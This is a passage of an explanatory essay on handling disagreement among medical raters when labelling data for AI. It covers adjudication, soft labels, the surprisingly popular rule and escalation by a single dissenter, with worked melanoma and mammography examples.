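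Most of these remedies reduce misses but increase false alarms, and a clinic can make the same trade more easily by lowering its quorum. Extra targets could still be useful if they keep people searching for longer, because no voting rule can recover a cancer that everyone stopped looking for. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 23 seconds to declare an image clear when extra targets were included, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading people about their performance also works, but a hospital could hardly justify doing this to its radiologists.

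### Majority labels and adjudicated labels

Discussion can preserve a correct minority opinion that a vote would discard. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues showed this in 2018 for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. Retinal specialists graded photographs of the eye separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, a majority vote of general ophthalmologists had a specificity of 98.1% for moderate or worse disease but a sensitivity of only 83.8%.

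The researchers also examined 193 images on which the specialists' majority opinion before discussion differed from their final consensus. The most common reason, in 36% of these images, was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that look like red dots. A specialist who has spotted one can point it out for the others to check, so adjudication should help most with this kind of error. It should help less with borderline cases where everyone has seen the same thing but weighs it differently.

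The comparison with the general ophthalmologists is weaker than it looks because the specialists differed from them in training as well as in method, and the specialists' consensus was correct by definition. Still, the result changed how developers could spend money on labels. The team used a small adjudicated set to tune an algorithm trained mostly on ordinary grades. Together with sharper images, this raised its AUC from 0.934 to 0.986. That algorithm is now old, but reserving adjudication for a small, carefully chosen set remains good practice.

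Later work tried to predict which images would need discussion. Raghu and colleagues built a model that predicted experts' disagreement about retinopathy with an AUC of 0.78, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. In their own study, Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict disagreement among physicians grading AI answers. They suggest that the difficulty of an image may help a model predict disagreement more than the wording of a medical conversation does.

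### Training on the spread of opinion

Developers can train a model without first settling every disagreement. If one of four raters calls a lesion melanoma and the other three call it harmless, a majority label of "harmless" discards the dissent. A soft label keeps it by recording that 25% of the raters chose melanoma, and the model learns to give similar lesions an intermediate probability.

Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, use soft labels to separate two reasons for doubt. A case may be inherently ambiguous, or the model may not have learned enough about similar cases. They train several copies of a model and measure the first kind of doubt by averaging p × (1 − p) over the copies, where p is each copy's probability. They measure the second kind by the variance of p between copies.

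Suppose three copies give a lesion probabilities of melanoma of 20%, 30% and 40%. The measure of ambiguity is 0.203 and the variance between copies is 0.007, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the lesion being ambiguous. If the copies instead give 0%, 0% and 90%, the average is still 30%, but the ambiguity falls to 0.03 and the variance rises to 0.18. The uncertainty then comes mainly from the copies having learned different things, and more training cases might help. The full method calculates the variance from copies trained on ordinary labels and the ambiguity from copies retrained on the experts' votes.

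The researchers tested such estimates by having a system pass its most uncertain cases to an expert, then checking the errors in the rest. Their method improved the quality of the uncertainty estimates over the next best method by 50% on one set of images and 49% on outlining structures in the eye. The improvement was only 9% on biomedical questions and 7% on outlining lung nodules.

In a 2023 study of skin conditions, Stutz and colleagues applied the same idea to testing. They scored AI systems against many plausible sets of answers that fitted the dermatologists' conflicting opinions. They found that the usual method, which uses a single answer per case, greatly overstated the systems' performance.

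Disagreement seems to carry information about the patient in some tasks but not in others. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which features based on a crowd's disagreement were nearly useless for classifying melanoma. Genuine medical ambiguity barely affected how often physicians disagreed about AI answers. A split vote can result from carelessness or a vague question, and a model trained on such votes will learn to make uncertain predictions without a medical reason.

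A soft label also measures how many raters flagged a lesion, not the probability of disease. In the example with 10,000 lesions, one flag out of three gives a soft label of 33%, but only about one such lesion in 500 (0.2%) is melanoma. A clinic that compared the model's 33% with a biopsy threshold of 1% would remove almost every lesion that any rater had flagged. Soft labels record disagreement, but someone still has to calibrate the model against biopsy results before applying a threshold based on the relative harm of missed melanomas and unnecessary biopsies.

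### The surprisingly popular rule

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a voting rule that can select a minority's answer even when no one knows which raters are experts. Each rater answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted.

Suppose that 30% of a crowd recognises a pale melanoma. These raters know that most people miss such lesions, so they predict that 25% will say "melanoma". The other 70% see an ordinary mole and predict 10%. The actual share, 30%, exceeds the average prediction, 14.5%, so the rule selects "melanoma" even though most of the crowd said "harmless".

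The raters' predictions act as a quorum that can be set without biopsy results. The cautious raters in the earlier quorum example flag 40% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions. If they know these rates but not the diagnosis, each will predict that between 10% and 40% of raters will flag the lesion. In a large crowd, the actual share will be above these predictions for a melanoma and below them for a harmless lesion.

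Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on dermatologists' judgments of 80 skin lesions, half of them malignant, and on questions about state capitals, general knowledge and art prices. Across all 490 questions, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The sample of 80 lesions is too small to show how much dermatologists in particular would gain, and its share of malignant lesions is higher than a clinic would see.

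With a small panel, the surprisingly popular rule would have trouble with rare disease. If the three raters in the example knew their own error rates and the prevalence, they would expect about 10% of the panel to flag a typical lesion. One flag out of three is 33%, so the rule would choose "melanoma" whenever any rater did. It would then match the single-flag rule, including its 2,700 needless biopsies. The rule is also meant to find the most likely answer, but a clinic may want to act on a dangerous disease even when it is unlikely.

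### Letting one dissenter escalate

A clinic could keep the majority rule but let any outvoted rater escalate a case. Breast screening offers some evidence on the value of acting on one reader's concern. In 99,013 Dutch screens, the second radiologist added 612 recalls to the first one's 2,928 and found 82 more cancers (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*). That is 6.5 healthy women recalled per extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first radiologist. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, where disagreements went to a consensus discussion, double reading added 148 referrals and 37 cancers, or three healthy women per cancer. One woman whom the first reader had flagged was not referred after the discussion and later had an interval cancer.

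These ratios are far better than 500 to 1, mainly because the radiologists flagged so few healthy women. They support giving a right to escalate to specialists who flag cases sparingly. Arbitrators elsewhere dismissed many more cancers, so the right does little good if the arbitrator overrules dissent too readily.

Raters who flag freely would overwhelm the reviewer. In the worked example, 2,423 lesions have exactly one flag, and only 4.8 of them are melanomas. Melanoma is rarer among these escalated lesions (0.2%) than among all lesions (0.5%) because two raters have already cleared each one. People tend to miss targets that are this rare, and every benign biopsy would make the reviewer more inclined to say no. The reviewer would likely develop alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking warnings seriously because most are false.

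Letting raters escalate a case only when they are confident in their dissent would help. Suppose they say they are sure about half of the melanomas they flag and a tenth of the harmless lesions. The rule would then cut reviews from 2,423 to 244 and keep half of the melanomas. If the dermatologist from the earlier example reviews these cases, she finds 2.2 melanomas, with about 24 needless biopsies, or 11 for each melanoma. The other half of the flagged melanomas would go unreviewed to keep her workload manageable. Dissenters should also have to mark what they saw, such as a patch of new pigment at one edge, so that she can check it instead of weighing one person's confidence against two others'.

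Escalating a doubtful mole could mean taking a second photograph in a few months instead of doing a biopsy, although waiting is also risky if the lesion is a fast-growing melanoma. Two physicians often disagree about whether an AI's advice should have included an emergency referral. Escalation is much easier to justify in those cases, because asking a third physician takes a few minutes and, unlike a biopsy, leaves no scar.

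A clinic would struggle to tell from its own records whether the right was working, because each rater would be the only one to flag a melanoma fewer than twice in 10,000 lesions. That is far too few cases to distinguish a perceptive dissenter from a nervous one. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into radiologists' work to measure how many they miss. A skin clinic could do the same with pale melanomas, and check whether the rater who spots one speaks up and whether the reviewer listens.
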